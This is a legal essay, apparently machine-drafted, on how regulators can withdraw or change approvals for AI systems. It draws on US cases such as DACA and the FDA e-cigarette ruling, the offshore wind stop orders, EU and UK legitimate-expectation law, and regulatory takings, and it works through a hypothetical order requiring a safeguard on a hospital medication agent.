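Everyone in the case agreed that the department could end DACA. It lost by five votes to four because of omissions in Duke's memorandum. The Attorney General's objection was based on a lower court's ruling about work permits and benefits under a similar programme. Duke could have withdrawn those and kept the protection from deportation, but she did not explain why she ended that too. The Court compared this to a mistake by the US road-safety regulator in the 1980s. The regulator had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. When it decided that the seatbelts would not work well, it dropped the whole requirement without considering requiring airbags alone.

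Duke had also failed to consider what people had done because of the programme. According to Quimbee's *The DACA Case*, a summary for law students, some had begun careers or enrolled in college expecting to stay. The government replied that the 2012 memorandum had conferred no substantive rights and that each grant lasted only two years. The Court, as quoted in the Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Strikes Down DACA Rescission*, called these disclaimers "surely pertinent" to the strength of the reliance. But the department had to assess this itself, and it had not.

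Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum, in which she gave additional policy reasons and said that the reliance interests did not outweigh them. The Court refused to rely on these new reasons. When a court finds an agency's explanation inadequate, the agency may either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, following the procedure for a new decision. Nielsen had left the old decision in place, so the department could use only the reason it had given at the time.

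The ruling came in June 2020. President Joe Biden took office seven months later and immediately issued an order on DACA, according to Dorf on Law's *United States v. Texas, Regents, and the Roberts Legacy on DACA* (2023). The previous administration had spent most of its term in litigation over a memorandum that it could have written properly in a few weeks.

### Guidance that never settled on a position

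Companies have a much weaker case if the agency never committed itself. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), a Supreme Court case, two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued that the FDA had misled them about how to win approval. Most e-cigarettes had been on sale illegally since 2016, when the FDA brought them under the tobacco law, but the agency delayed enforcement to give manufacturers time to apply. By the September 2020 deadline, more than 500 companies had applied for approval of over 6.5 million products. The FDA refused about 1.2 million of them in its first wave of decisions.

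The two companies said the FDA had told applicants that they needed no particular type of study, then rejected everyone who lacked a randomized trial or a study following the same people over time. A federal appeals court agreed that the FDA had changed the requirements after the companies applied. It called this a "surprise switcheroo", as the National Law Review reported. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling.

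Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it knew it was changing course and offered good reasons, taking account of serious reliance. The companies' claim that the FDA had changed its evidence requirements failed at the first question. The FDA had discussed many kinds of study and said how persuasive each was likely to be, but it had never promised that any of them would be enough. It had warned that reviews of existing research were a "less robust form of support", and both companies had relied on such a review. They had hoped for a lenient standard, and the Court accepted that the guidance might have led them to expect one, but the FDA had not committed to it.

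They also argued that the FDA had signalled in 2020 that it was mainly worried about e-cigarettes with cartridges, which theirs did not use. The Court found that the FDA had not promised to leave other products alone, and said that a belief about how an agency is likely to use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. An agency that chooses which violations to pursue first has not said that the others are lawful. The Court said its earlier cases had set a much higher bar, citing the decades of reliance in the overtime case as an example.

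The companies did better on the FDA's handling of their plans for keeping products away from minors. The FDA had described such plans as "critical" to an application, then decided not to read theirs "for the sake of efficiency". It did not ask the Supreme Court to overturn the finding that this was an error, but argued that the error made no difference because it had rejected other companies with very similar plans. The Court sent that issue back to the appeals court. Of the FDA's earlier statements, only the most specific assurance caused it trouble.

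For AI, this ruling mainly affects developers with something weaker than an approval. An FDA pilot reportedly lets companies offer medical AI to patients before proving it is safe. Those companies are in a similar position to the e-cigarette makers, who were selling their products only because the agency had delayed enforcement. A developer whose model went through government testing without objection has an even weaker claim. Even clear guidance may not help much, because the Supreme Court noted that it had usually applied the doctrine to more formal positions and left open whether non-binding guidance counts.

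The hospital developer has an actual approval, so it should easily establish that there was a policy to change. Its difficulty is that it has relied on the approval for only a year. Time is probably only one measure of reliance, though, and money tied to a specific approval is another. The reference to decades might suggest that a year is too short, but hardly any AI company could meet that standard, and DACA was only five years old when Duke ended it. In any case, a careful regulator would treat the $40 million as serious, because discussing it takes only a page or two and a court might strike down the whole order if the regulator ignored it.

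### Stopping wind farms that were nearly finished

The four Supreme Court cases were about policies that applied to many people. An AI approval is more like a permit for a single project, and recent disputes over offshore wind farms show how judges treat such permits.

Revolution Wind is a wind farm of 65 turbines off Rhode Island and Connecticut, built by the Danish company Ørsted and its partners for $6.2 billion. The US Interior Department approved the construction plan in 2023, as part of a permitting process that took more than nine years (Gallucci, 2026, *Trump goes after an offshore wind farm that’s already up and running*). In August 2025, when the project was 80% complete, the department ordered all work at sea to stop.

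The order cited national security concerns without specifying them. About a month later, Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal trial court in Washington blocked it and called it "the height of arbitrary and capricious" action. The Hartford Business Journal's *Judge orders Trump administration to lift Revolution Wind stop-work order* reports that he found no new information that could justify stopping the work, and noted that Ørsted was losing more than $2 million a day. E&E News' *Offshore wind scores rare win in Trump era* reports that he also said the government had not shown how the project was breaching its permit.

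The government's other statements cannot have helped its case. WorkBoat's *Revolution Wind cleared to restart work* quotes the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, telling a conference that month that offshore wind had no future under this administration because it was too expensive and unreliable. Those might be good reasons for a policy, but the order gave different ones. The department had also earlier halted another project, Empire Wind, and then let it resume without explaining why its objections no longer applied, according to the news report *Judge lets construction on an offshore wind farm resume*.

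In December 2025 the department tried again, against five projects. Its new evidence was a classified report in which the Defense Department argued that turbines could disrupt military radar, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Revolution Wind May Proceed with Its Offshore Wind Energy Project*. Revolution Wind was by then almost 90% complete. Lamberth blocked the order for that project in January and the one for Sunrise Wind in February. Sunrise Wind was 45% complete and had cost $7 billion, according to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026). Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that some judges suggested the government was not making the security argument in good faith.

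These were preliminary injunctions, which a judge grants early in a case to preserve the situation until trial. The courts found only that the companies were likely to win, and one judge issued both the Revolution and Sunrise rulings. Still, the rulings suggest that courts will not uphold an order on the basis of new evidence if the agency cannot connect that evidence to the step it is taking. *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* (Farah and Clark, 2026) reports that the department lost a separate case about a freeze on new wind approvals and dropped its appeal in June 2026.

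The government then turned to a lawsuit that a local group, Green Oceans, had filed in 2024 to overturn the approval of Revolution Wind. On 9 October 2026 the Interior Department told the court that it largely agreed the approval should go back to the department for another look. By then all 65 turbines were standing, and the wind farm had been supplying power since March. Gallucci quotes the department as saying that it was "complying with a briefing schedule, not announcing a policy change". If the department withdraws the approval, it will have to acknowledge a policy change and explain what should happen to a $6.2 billion wind farm and the customers who use its electricity.

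Experts told Gallucci that the request had no immediate effect on the project and that the process could last into early 2027. Later that month, the government asked to reconsider the permit for a wind farm off Massachusetts. It was the fourth project the government had targeted in recent months, according to ABC News' *Trump administration wants to reconsider permit for offshore wind project* (2026). Revolution Wind has meanwhile reached full capacity, according to Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*.

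The hospital developer would probably ask for the same kind of injunction. A judge would consider whether the developer was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, how the hardships compared, and what the public interest required. A regulator with test results and an estimate of $3 million a month in harm to patients would be in a much stronger position than the Interior Department was. If the regulator worried that publishing the tests would show people how to trigger the failure, it could give the judge the full results under seal and publish a summary, so that the developer and the public could still evaluate its reason.

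### What the regulator should put in writing

A regulator can reduce these cases to five tasks, and it should finish all of them before it issues the order.

1. **Admit the change.** Quote the earlier finding and say that it no longer stands. The FCC did this with its rulings on expletives. There is little to gain from claiming that the new position was always the real one, because the developer will have the old approval in its files.

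2. **State the new evidence.** Explain what the agency has learned and why it reached a different conclusion before. An agency may also change its mind about the same evidence, since the law lets it adopt a policy that it now considers better, but then it has to explain what it thinks it got wrong.

3. **Identify who relied on the approval, and how much.** Ask the developer and its customers for figures and set a short deadline. The regulator should also look for people who are unlikely to reply, such as the patients in the hospital case.

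4. **Consider narrower options.** The natural ones to begin with would keep part of the approval in force. Duke and the road-safety regulator both went wrong by finding fault with one part of a policy and abandoning all of it.

5. **Explain the balance.** Say why the benefits justify the cost to those who relied on the approval. The Labor Department acknowledged the dealers' reliance, but it never said why its new rule was worth the disruption.

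The amount of detail should depend on what is at stake. If a developer had installed the agent in two hospitals as a trial, a paragraph on reliance would probably be enough.

### A statement of reasons for the hospital order

Suppose the tests showed that the hospital agent sometimes reissues a medication order after a doctor has cancelled it. The regulator wants the safeguard in every hospital within 30 days, and the developer has confirmed that it can meet that deadline. The statement might read as follows, with invented details for the tests and the hospitals' replies.

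> A year ago we approved this agent to manage medication orders in hospitals, and we found that it carried out cancellations reliably. We no longer hold that view, and this order changes the conditions of the approval. We based our earlier finding on tests in which the hospital's computer network worked normally. When we interrupted the network in new tests, the agent reissued cancelled orders in 9 of 3,000 cases. We estimate that the safeguard would reduce expected harm to patients by $3 million a month. We attach the tests and our calculation. The developer has spent $40 million deploying the agent in 300 hospitals, and adding the safeguard will cost it $20 million. Hospitals told us that they would have to retrain staff, but they did not estimate the cost. We regard these interests as serious. We considered a warning to staff, but the agent reissues orders without alerting anyone. We considered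 requiring a pharmacist to confirm each order, which would prevent most of the harm, but most hospitals told us they do not have enough pharmacists to do this for a year. We also considered requiring the safeguard only in the next version, which would cost $5 million but leave patients at risk for the 12 months that the present version will remain in service. Hospitals may therefore use the agent only with the safeguard, starting 30 days from today. We expect the safeguard to prevent about $33 million in harm over the remaining 11 months, which is $13 million more than it costs to add. Retraining would have to cost more than about $43,000 per hospital to change that result, and we have seen no evidence that it would. The developer can keep its deployment in use, and we will impose no penalty for use of the agent before the deadline.

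The developer could still argue that hospital networks fail less often than the regulator assumed. If the real harm were below about $1.8 million a month, the retrofit would cost more than it saved. But this would be a dispute about evidence, and a court may not substitute its own judgement for the regulator's if the regulator has examined the relevant data and reasoned sensibly from it.

A regulator in a hurry might write this instead.

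> We carefully considered all submissions and concluded that continued use of the agent is not consistent with our commitment to patient safety. The approval stated that we could amend it at any time, so the developer was not entitled to rely on it. All use must stop in 30 days.

This version would probably fail even if the regulator had the same test results on file. It omits the regulator's earlier finding that the agent was safe and what has happened since. Claiming "careful consideration" was not enough for the Labor Department, and the point about amendment repeats the government's mistake over DACA. The regulator has also ordered 300 hospitals to stop using the agent without mentioning a safeguard that it knows would fix the problem.

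The regulator's lawyers could not easily fix the problem later. They could elaborate on patient safety, since the order does mention it, but a judge would examine the additions critically. They could not add a new reason, such as doubts about the developer's honesty. To rely on one, the regulator would have to go through the procedure again and issue a new order.

### Whether the doctrine protects old policy too much

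Critics object that the doctrine makes even bad old policies hard to remove. An agency can approve a product without discussing reliance, because nobody has relied on the approval yet, but it must write a much longer document to withdraw that approval a few years later. *(Chief Justice) Roberts’ Rules of Reliance*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours lower immigration, points out that the Court protected DACA recipients even though officials had told them from the start that they had no substantive rights and could lose their status at any time. On this view, an agency cannot prevent reliance even by warning people against it.

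The case law also looks uneven. The government lost the DACA case despite its disclaimers, while vague guidance protected the FDA against the e-cigarette makers. The expletives and DACA cases were each decided by one vote, and Chief Justice Roberts was the only justice in the majority both times. This raises the suspicion that some votes depended on what the justices thought of the policy.

Part of this difference is better explained by what each group had received from the government. DACA recipients had each applied for and received an individual grant, while the e-cigarette makers had received only general advice about applications that might be denied. The Supreme Court noted in the e-cigarette case that DACA had used a standardized review that resembled deciding individual cases. An AI developer with an approval is closer to the DACA recipients in this respect. The Court's ruling for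 the FDA was unanimous, which suggests that the justices now largely agree on the test.

Defenders of the doctrine reply that an agency must give reasons for a change but need not keep the old policy. Ginsburg made this point about overtime, and nobody in the DACA case doubted that the department could end the programme. The doctrine also applies equally to changes in either direction. On the day of the expletives ruling, a contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy asked whether Scalia's opinion was good news for President Barack Obama, whose new administration would want to reverse many of its predecessor's policies.

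This reply seems right about the law, but it understates the effect of delay. The last administration to try to end DACA ran out of time, and Ørsted finished its turbines while the injunctions were in force. In the hospital example, if a court sent the order back for a better explanation, the regulator might lose six months. Over those months, the expected harm to patients would be $18 million, and half of the current version's remaining time in service would pass. The retrofit would then save less than its $20 million cost, so the regulator might no longer be able to justify the order. A developer could therefore get most of what it wanted by winning on procedure, even if every judge agreed that the agent was dangerous.

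## Respecting legitimate expectations under EU and UK law

A regulator in Europe may have to do more than explain a reversal well. EU and UK courts protect "legitimate expectations", which an authority creates through its assurances or practice. Depending on the case, someone who held such an expectation may get a hearing, more time, compensation or, occasionally, what the authority promised. The hospital developer would therefore have arguments in Europe that it lacks in the United States, though they are weaker than they first appear.

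### The EU test

An EU court first asks whether the authority gave an assurance, which the claimant must prove. The assurance can take any form, as long as the information in it is precise, unconditional and consistent. In *FVE Holýšov I s. r. o. and Others v European Commission*, Czech solar companies relied on a letter from the European Commission. The General Court found that the letter did not settle the matter, partly because the Commission kept asking the Czech authorities for information after sending it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld that ruling in 2021, according to Lexxion's *Legitimate Expectations and the “Right” to State Aid*.

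The assurance must also come from someone who has, or reasonably appears to have, authority to give it. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Elmeka NE v Ipourgos Ikonomikon* (2006) reports that, in a Greek VAT dispute, the Court of Justice left the national court to decide whether the taxpayer could reasonably have believed that a competent authority had made the decision.

Next, the court asks whether the expectation was reasonable and whether a "prudent and circumspect" business would have foreseen the change, two questions that overlap considerably. A business that could have foreseen the new measure has no claim, and nobody may expect an authority not to use a discretion it openly holds.

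Finally, an overriding public interest can defeat a well-founded expectation. In *Affish* (1997), the Commission had banned fish products from Japan after inspectors found serious hygiene problems in some factories. A Dutch importer already had goods on the way. The Court of Justice held that the risk to health justified applying the ban without a transitional arrangement.

### Dairy farmers who accepted payment to stop

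The Court of Justice's best-known ruling in favour of claimants is *Mulder* (120/86, 1988). In 1977 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had too much milk and offered farmers a premium if they stopped selling it for five years. The surplus persisted, so in 1984 the Community introduced a levy on any milk that a farmer delivered above a quota. Each quota was based on deliveries in a single earlier year, and the Netherlands chose 1983. Farmers who had sold nothing that year because they had accepted the premium received no quota and would have owed the levy on all their milk.

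The Court declared the quota rules invalid because they gave these farmers no quota. As it restated in *Heinrich Wehrs v Hauptzollamt Lüneburg* (1992), a farmer who stops production cannot expect to return to an unchanged market. But if the Community has paid him to stop for a limited time, he can expect not to face restrictions imposed because he accepted. A farmer who stopped for his own reasons had no such protection, as the Court of First Instance explained in *Bernard Beusmans v Council of the European Union and Commission* (2001).

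The Court of Justice left the Community's legislature to design a quota for these farmers. The legislature needed two attempts because the Court struck down some of the conditions in the first. The Court held the Community liable for damages in 1992 but did not fix the amount for the first claimants until January 2000. According to the Court of First Instance, farmers also had to show that they had intended to resume production.

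An AI regulator would repeat the mistake if it persuaded a developer to suspend sales during a safety study and then allocated licences based on sales in that period. The hospital developer has no such complaint, because the safeguard responds to a fault in its product.

### Fuel and solar subsidies that ended early

Plantanol, a German company, sold a fuel that mixed diesel with 50 to 60% rapeseed oil. German law was due to exempt the vegetable oil from fuel tax until the end of 2009. With two weeks' notice, the legislature ended the exemption for such blends from 1 January 2007, three years early, and instead required fuel suppliers to sell a minimum share of biofuel. Plantanol suspended its business in July 2007.

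In *Plantanol GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Darmstadt* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Germany could end the exemption early, even without exceptional circumstances. It left the German court to decide whether a prudent business could have foreseen the change, and the evidence was mixed. Since 2004 the law had required ministers to review the exemption in case it overcompensated producers. The governing parties had announced in November 2005 that they would replace it, and a draft law followed in April 2006. But a new energy tax law that took effect in August 2006 confirmed the 2009 date. Plantanol also said that the customs office did not know what had changed when the company contacted it in January 2007.

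The Italian companies in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Agrenergy* (2019) had a weaker case. Their solar plants began operating in February 2012, and they wanted the rates set by a 2011 scheme. Large plants running by the end of August 2011 qualified automatically, but later ones needed a high enough place on a register. In March 2012 the scheme's yearly cost reached €6 billion, the level at which the government could rewrite it. The register stayed closed for the second half of the year, and in July a new decree cut the rates. The companies admitted knowing that the money had run out. The Court of Justice found no breach, subject to the Italian court's checks, because the published rules had made it clear from the start that support might change.

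Even a long contract may offer little protection. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, an adviser to the Court, concluded in 2020 that Italian solar operators with 20-year contracts could not expect the same payments for the full term, according to pv magazine's *EU law permits member states to amend or withdraw FIT payment terms* (2020). The Court largely agreed in April 2021 about payments not yet due. Investors have also brought such disputes under investment treaties, with different results.

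The risk in these cases is that judges will treat every change as foreseeable, since any legislature can amend any law. Revuelta Pérez (2019) argues that Spanish courts misapplied the prudent-operator test when they reviewed cuts to support for green electricity. *Plantanol* sensibly suggests that a general possibility of change counts for less if the legislature has recently confirmed a specific date.

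AI developers in the EU have had plenty of warning that the rules may change. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) examines drafts of the Act and concludes that its flexible parts, such as delegated acts and technical standards, make the law less predictable. Under *Agrenergy*, that flexibility would weaken a developer's claim to have expected stable rules.

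### Slot-machine licences that lapsed overnight

The case closest to an AI approval is *Berlington Hungary and Others* (2015), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, because the claimants lost licences they already held. Hungary had let licensed companies run slot machines in amusement arcades since 1991. In November 2011 it raised the monthly tax on most machines from 100,000 to 500,000 forints and added a tax on revenue. The companies said a typical machine took in only 200,000 forints a month. Hungary also required them to connect their machines to a central server from January 2013, and they spent money preparing to do so.

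The companies never got to use the new system, because on 1 October 2012 the Hungarian government proposed banning slot machines outside casinos. Parliament adopted the ban the next day, it took effect on 10 October, and the arcade licences lapsed on 11 October. Hungary gave the companies no compensation and no time to adapt, and five of them sued for damages.

The Court of Justice accepted that preventing crime and gambling addiction could justify restrictions. It also repeated that a business cannot expect the law never to change and can only challenge how the state introduces the change. But a legislature that revokes licences for an economic activity must give the holders either enough time to adapt or reasonable compensation. The Court considered the companies' interests especially vulnerable if they had made costly investments under the server plan and the state then suddenly abandoned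 it.

The Court of Justice left the Budapest court to decide whether Hungary was really pursuing its stated aims, given that it had later issued seven new casino licences and allowed casinos to offer online slot machines. The Court of Justice thought these changes could be consistent with steering gamblers towards better-controlled venues, but only if crime and addiction had been a real problem. The Budapest court also had to apply the rule on transitions to the facts, and it could award damages only if it found a sufficiently serious breach that had directly caused the losses. The companies' lawyers later reported success in Hungary's Supreme Court, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Szabo Kelemen and Partners Successful for Gambling Operators in Claim for Damages*.

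*Berlington* sets no minimum length for a transition, and the state can choose to pay compensation instead. The case also doesn't settle what happens when a licensed product turns out to be dangerous, because Hungary was not responding to a newly discovered fault in the machines. A regulator facing an immediate threat to patients would rely on *Affish*. Cases are harder when the threat is serious but the regulator can contain it for a few months in some other way.

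### Fair procedure and promised outcomes in the UK

UK judges ask whether the authority made a statement that was clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. They then decide whether the expectation is procedural or substantive. A procedural expectation entitles someone to a fair process before the authority changes its position, while a substantive one concerns the result, and a court may hold the authority to it.

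Young (2021), in *Stuck at a Crossroad*, gives a Hong Kong case from 1983 as an example of a procedural legitimate expectation. The government had announced that it would interview illegal immigrants from Macau who came forward and consider each case on its merits. The announcement entitled them to the promised interview, but it did not entitle them to stay.

*Coughlan* (1999) established substantive legitimate expectations in English law. Ms Coughlan was severely disabled and lived in a hospital that her health authority wanted to close. The authority moved her and seven other patients to Mardon House after promising that it would be their "home for life", but later decided to close Mardon House too. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power. The authority had not shown that any public interest overrode the promise, according to the Legal Action Group's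 *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*.

The judges described three possible outcomes. Sometimes the authority need only consider its earlier policy before changing it, and sometimes it must consult first. In other cases, the court weighs fairness to the individual against the reason for the change. Ms Coughlan's case was of the third kind because the authority had made its promise to only a few people, which gave the promise "the character of a contract". Young contrasts her with prisoners who had hoped for earlier release under a general policy. When the government tightened that policy, the courts held that the prisoners could expect only to have their cases considered under whatever policy was then in force.

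Even a clear personal promise may not secure the promised outcome. A London council promised Mr Bibi's homeless family a permanent home within 18 months because it wrongly believed the law required this. The Court of Appeal ordered the council only to take its promise into account when it allocated homes. The court did not order the council to give the family the next suitable home, because it was the council's job to choose between them and other people in need.

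### Who has to prove what

In a UK legitimate expectation case, the burden of proof shifts from the claimant to the government. In *Paponette* (2010), minibus-taxi owners in Trinidad agreed to move to a new terminal after the government assured them that a competing state bus company would not control them there. The government later gave the company that control, and the company charged the owners for using the terminal. The Privy Council in London, Trinidad's final court of appeal, held that the owners had to prove their expectation but that the government then had to justify defeating it. The government lost because it had offered no evidence of an overriding interest, or even that it had considered its promise.

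If an authority gives a genuine policy reason, judges may accept it fairly readily. *Finucane* (2019) concerned Pat Finucane, a Belfast solicitor whom loyalist gunmen murdered in 1989 with help from agents of the state. In 2004 the British government promised a public inquiry, but in 2011 a new government chose instead to have a single lawyer review the documents. The UK Supreme Court found that the promise had been clear but let the government depart from it, because ministers had acted in good faith on a matter of high policy. Finucane's widow succeeded on a separate human-rights ground, because no investigation had yet met the required standard. The government announced a public inquiry in 2024.

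Courts are most deferential on national security. In 1984 the British government barred staff at GCHQ, its communications-intelligence agency, from belonging to trade unions. It did not consult the unions first, although its past practice would normally have entitled them to consultation. The House of Lords, then the highest court, required evidence that security was the real reason for not consulting them. Once it had that evidence, it left ministers to judge what security required.

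In the EU, too, a state that restricts a business must supply evidence for the restriction, as the Court of Justice held in *Berlington*. On scientific questions, though, judges intervene only if the authority made an obvious mistake. In 1998 the EU withdrew its authorisation for virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although its own scientific advisers had seen no immediate danger. Pfizer, the only producer, sued and lost in 2002. The court said that the EU could act before the science was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The hospital regulator has much firmer evidence than the EU had, since it has watched the agent reissue cancelled orders.

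### Three assurances to the hospital developer

Suppose the regulator had assured the developer that it could use the current version for its full service life without further safeguards. The strength of the developer's claim would depend on how the regulator gave this assurance.

**A formal certificate** gives the developer its best case, because the regulator addressed one company about one product. In the EU, a prudent developer would still know that authorities can act against a dangerous system even if it complies with every rule. It could expect time to adapt to the safeguard, but not to avoid it. The order gives the developer 30 days, which it has confirmed is enough, and leaves the approval in force, so *Berlington* would probably not help it. If the developer needed four months, it could fairly ask the regulator to show why hospitals could not use a temporary precaution until then.

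A UK court might treat the certificate much like the promise in *Coughlan*. The regulator would then have to prove an overriding interest, and the expected $3 million a month in harm to patients should be enough. The result could differ if the regulator had found no new danger and only wanted all hospitals to use the same product.

If the certificate was unlawful from the start, perhaps because the regulator skipped a compulsory test, EU law is more flexible than the American rule that restored the knee implant's clearance. Under *Cargill v Produktschap voor Margarine, Vetten en Olien* (1991), an EU institution may withdraw an unlawful measure retroactively within a reasonable period, although the holder's expectations can limit this power.

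The developer's claim is weaker if it relied on a published guideline, because the regulator was addressing everyone and had not examined the developer's facts. *Taxation and protection for legitimate expectations* (Bates, 2011), a barrister's note on UK tax, also treats individual rulings and general guidance separately. The developer could expect the regulator to follow the guideline while it was in force, and perhaps to consult before changing it. The developer could also resist a penalty for having followed the guideline, but could not expect it to last for the whole 12 months.

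A developer that relied on an official's private email would have to show that it reasonably believed the official could speak for the regulator. A prudent company with $40 million at stake would have asked for formal confirmation, and a court would probably hold the failure to ask against the developer. English courts also will not enforce a promise that the public body as a whole had no power to make, as Young notes. Because of the email, the regulator might still decide not to fine the developer for the period before the mistake was corrected.

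In the United States, the developer could insist that the regulator give good reasons and properly consider its $40 million, but a court would rarely enforce the promise itself. The US government could have ended DACA with a better memorandum, but in *Berlington* a fuller explanation of the ban would not have made up for Hungary's failure to provide a transition. American judges sometimes get close to the European result, because they may find an agency's reasons inadequate if it ignores an obvious request for more time. An American lawyer would also recognise the order in Mr Bibi's case, which required the council to reconsider its promise.

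The email would offer the least protection in the United States. In a 1947 Supreme Court case, local agents for the federal crop insurer had told Idaho farmers that their wheat was insured, but the published regulations excluded it. Drought destroyed most of the wheat, and the Court held that the government did not have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government must check that its agents are acting within their authority.

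### Whether the doctrine ties regulators' hands

English judges at first resisted enforcing promised outcomes. One called the idea a "heresy" in 1997, two years before *Coughlan*. The worry was that enforcing an old promise would stop officials from using their judgement when circumstances change. Young recounts that Christopher Forsyth, a legal scholar who had argued for the doctrine in 1988, warned in 2011 that it might collapse into a vague excuse for judges to intervene. The objection to enforcing promises is especially strong for AI, because a regulator may make a promise about a system it does not yet understand well, and patients would bear the risk if the promise were binding.

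The case results suggest this worry is exaggerated. Claimants, such as the Italian solar companies, have often lost when they could have foreseen the change. In 2015 the UK government ended a tax exemption for renewable electricity with less than a month's notice. Generators challenged the decision and lost because, according to Estates Gazette, nobody had promised them that the exemption would last or that they would get notice of a change. The court said a prudent business would know that tax law can change without warning. Successful claimants had usually received something more specific, such as a payment to stop farming, a personal promise or a licence.

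These are leading cases, so they do not show how often such claims succeed or how many regulators left a weak rule in place because they feared a lawsuit. When claimants won, the courts seldom blocked the policy change. The Community kept its milk quotas after *Mulder*, and *Berlington* left Hungary free to close the arcades if it gave their owners a transition period or compensation. The main exception is Mardon House, where the authority had promised eight people a home for life and could show no public interest strong enough to justify breaking that promise.

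## Deciding whether developers must be compensated

A regulator that has the power and good reasons to change a rule may still owe money to the people affected by the change. Under *Berlington*, the state could choose between paying licence holders and giving them time, but in other cases the duty to pay depends on what the government took or what it had promised. The hospital developer might claim for the $40 million it spent on deployment, the profit it expected, the $20 million retrofit and the value of any confidential test data that the regulator reveals. The developer is unlikely to recover all of this anywhere, and in most places it would probably recover nothing for the retrofit.

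### When a US regulation takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Older cases held that a regulation protecting health or safety never required payment, however much value it destroyed. In 1922 the Supreme Court held instead that a regulation can be a taking if it "goes too far". It struck down a Pennsylvania law that barred coal companies from mining under houses, because the homeowners had bought their land on terms that allowed the mining. The Court upheld a very similar law in 1987, so the limit has never been precise.

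The usual test comes from *Penn Central* (1978). New York City had refused to allow a 53-storey office building on top of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark. According to FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings*, which reproduces a Library of Congress commentary, the Supreme Court considered three factors:

1. the economic impact of the rule on the owner;
2. how far the rule interfered with "investment-backed expectations", meaning plans on which the owner had spent money;
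3. the character of the government's action, since physically occupying property looks more like a taking than adjusting "the benefits and burdens of economic life" does.

Penn Central lost. It could still earn a reasonable return from the station, and the city let it transfer the unused building rights to other sites.

The first factor often favours the government, because courts compare what the owner lost with everything it still has. A dealer in artifacts made from eagle feathers lost his case after the government banned their sale, even though the ban covered stock he already owned. The Court pointed out that he could still exhibit the artifacts and charge admission. Owners do better if a rule leaves land with no economic use, which normally counts as a taking without any weighing of factors. But software in a hospital is more like the feathers than like land, and when the Court announced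 that rule in 1992, it said that owners of goods for sale should know that new regulation might make those goods worthless.

### A promise to keep test data secret

The second factor decided most of *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the closest US precedent for an AI developer that gives a regulator its safety tests. To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data that it had spent more than $23.6 million producing. A 1978 law allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when assessing competitors' products. Monsanto argued that the agency was taking its trade secrets.

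The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but whether disclosing Monsanto's data could be a taking depended on the law in force when the company submitted them. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not address confidentiality, and the Court held that a company in such a closely regulated industry could not assume its data would be kept secret. From then until the end of September 1978, the law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing those submitted in that period could be a taking. After that date, Monsanto knew the new terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its products.

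Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the agency from using the data. The law required competitors to offer payment for some uses, with arbitration if the companies could not agree on a price. If the payment did not cover Monsanto's loss, Monsanto could sue the government for the difference. A regulator may therefore be able to publish safety data it once promised to keep secret, but the government may have to pay for the secret's lost market value.

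### When the government agrees to bear the risk

A company has a much stronger claim to compensation if it has a contract with the government. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the collapse of many American savings banks in the 1980s. The government had insured the banks' deposits but could not afford to close all the failing banks, so it persuaded healthier banks and outside investors to take them over.

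The buyers were taking on more debts than assets. In return, regulators let them record the gap as an asset called "supervisory goodwill" and count it towards the capital that every bank had to hold. For example, Glendale Federal took over a Florida bank whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the goodwill, Glendale would immediately have been insolvent by about $460 million. The regulators had agreed to let it write off the goodwill over 40 years.

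In 1989 Congress stopped banks from counting goodwill in this way, apart from a limited allowance that it phased out by 1995. Regulators seized two of the three banks in the case, and Glendale survived only by raising a lot of new capital. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts. Congress was free to change the law, and the banks had to obey it, but the government had to pay damages. Justice David Souter compared the agreements to a promise that it will rain tomorrow. Nobody can control the weather, but whoever makes the promise must pay if it stays dry.

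Whether the government owes compensation depends heavily on the wording of the contract. Souter noted that another savings bank had lost a similar case because its agreement expressly let the government change the capital rules. He also cited a construction contract that made the government pay for complying with safety rules introduced after the parties signed it. An AI developer selling to a public hospital system could ask for the same clause.

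Companies filed about 122 cases over the promises, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A trial court awarded Glendale $909 million, but an appeals court overturned the award, and the bank ended up with about $381 million for costs it had incurred by relying on the promise.

An ordinary approval is not a contract of this kind. The regulator grants permission without getting a comparable service in return, and the holder usually has to follow later rules at its own expense.

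### Germany's nuclear reversal

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how a court can separate the losses a government must pay for from those it need not. In 2002 Germany decided to phase out its nuclear plants by limiting how much electricity each could still produce, without setting closing dates. The limits were based on a working life of 32 years, and owners could transfer unused amounts to newer plants.

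A new German government then decided the country needed nuclear power for longer. On 28 October 2010 parliament voted to increase the amounts of electricity that plants could produce, which extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima in Japan to melt down. Five days later the German environment ministry announced a moratorium. By August a new law had cancelled the extension and set a closing date for every plant, and some immediately lost the right to produce power.

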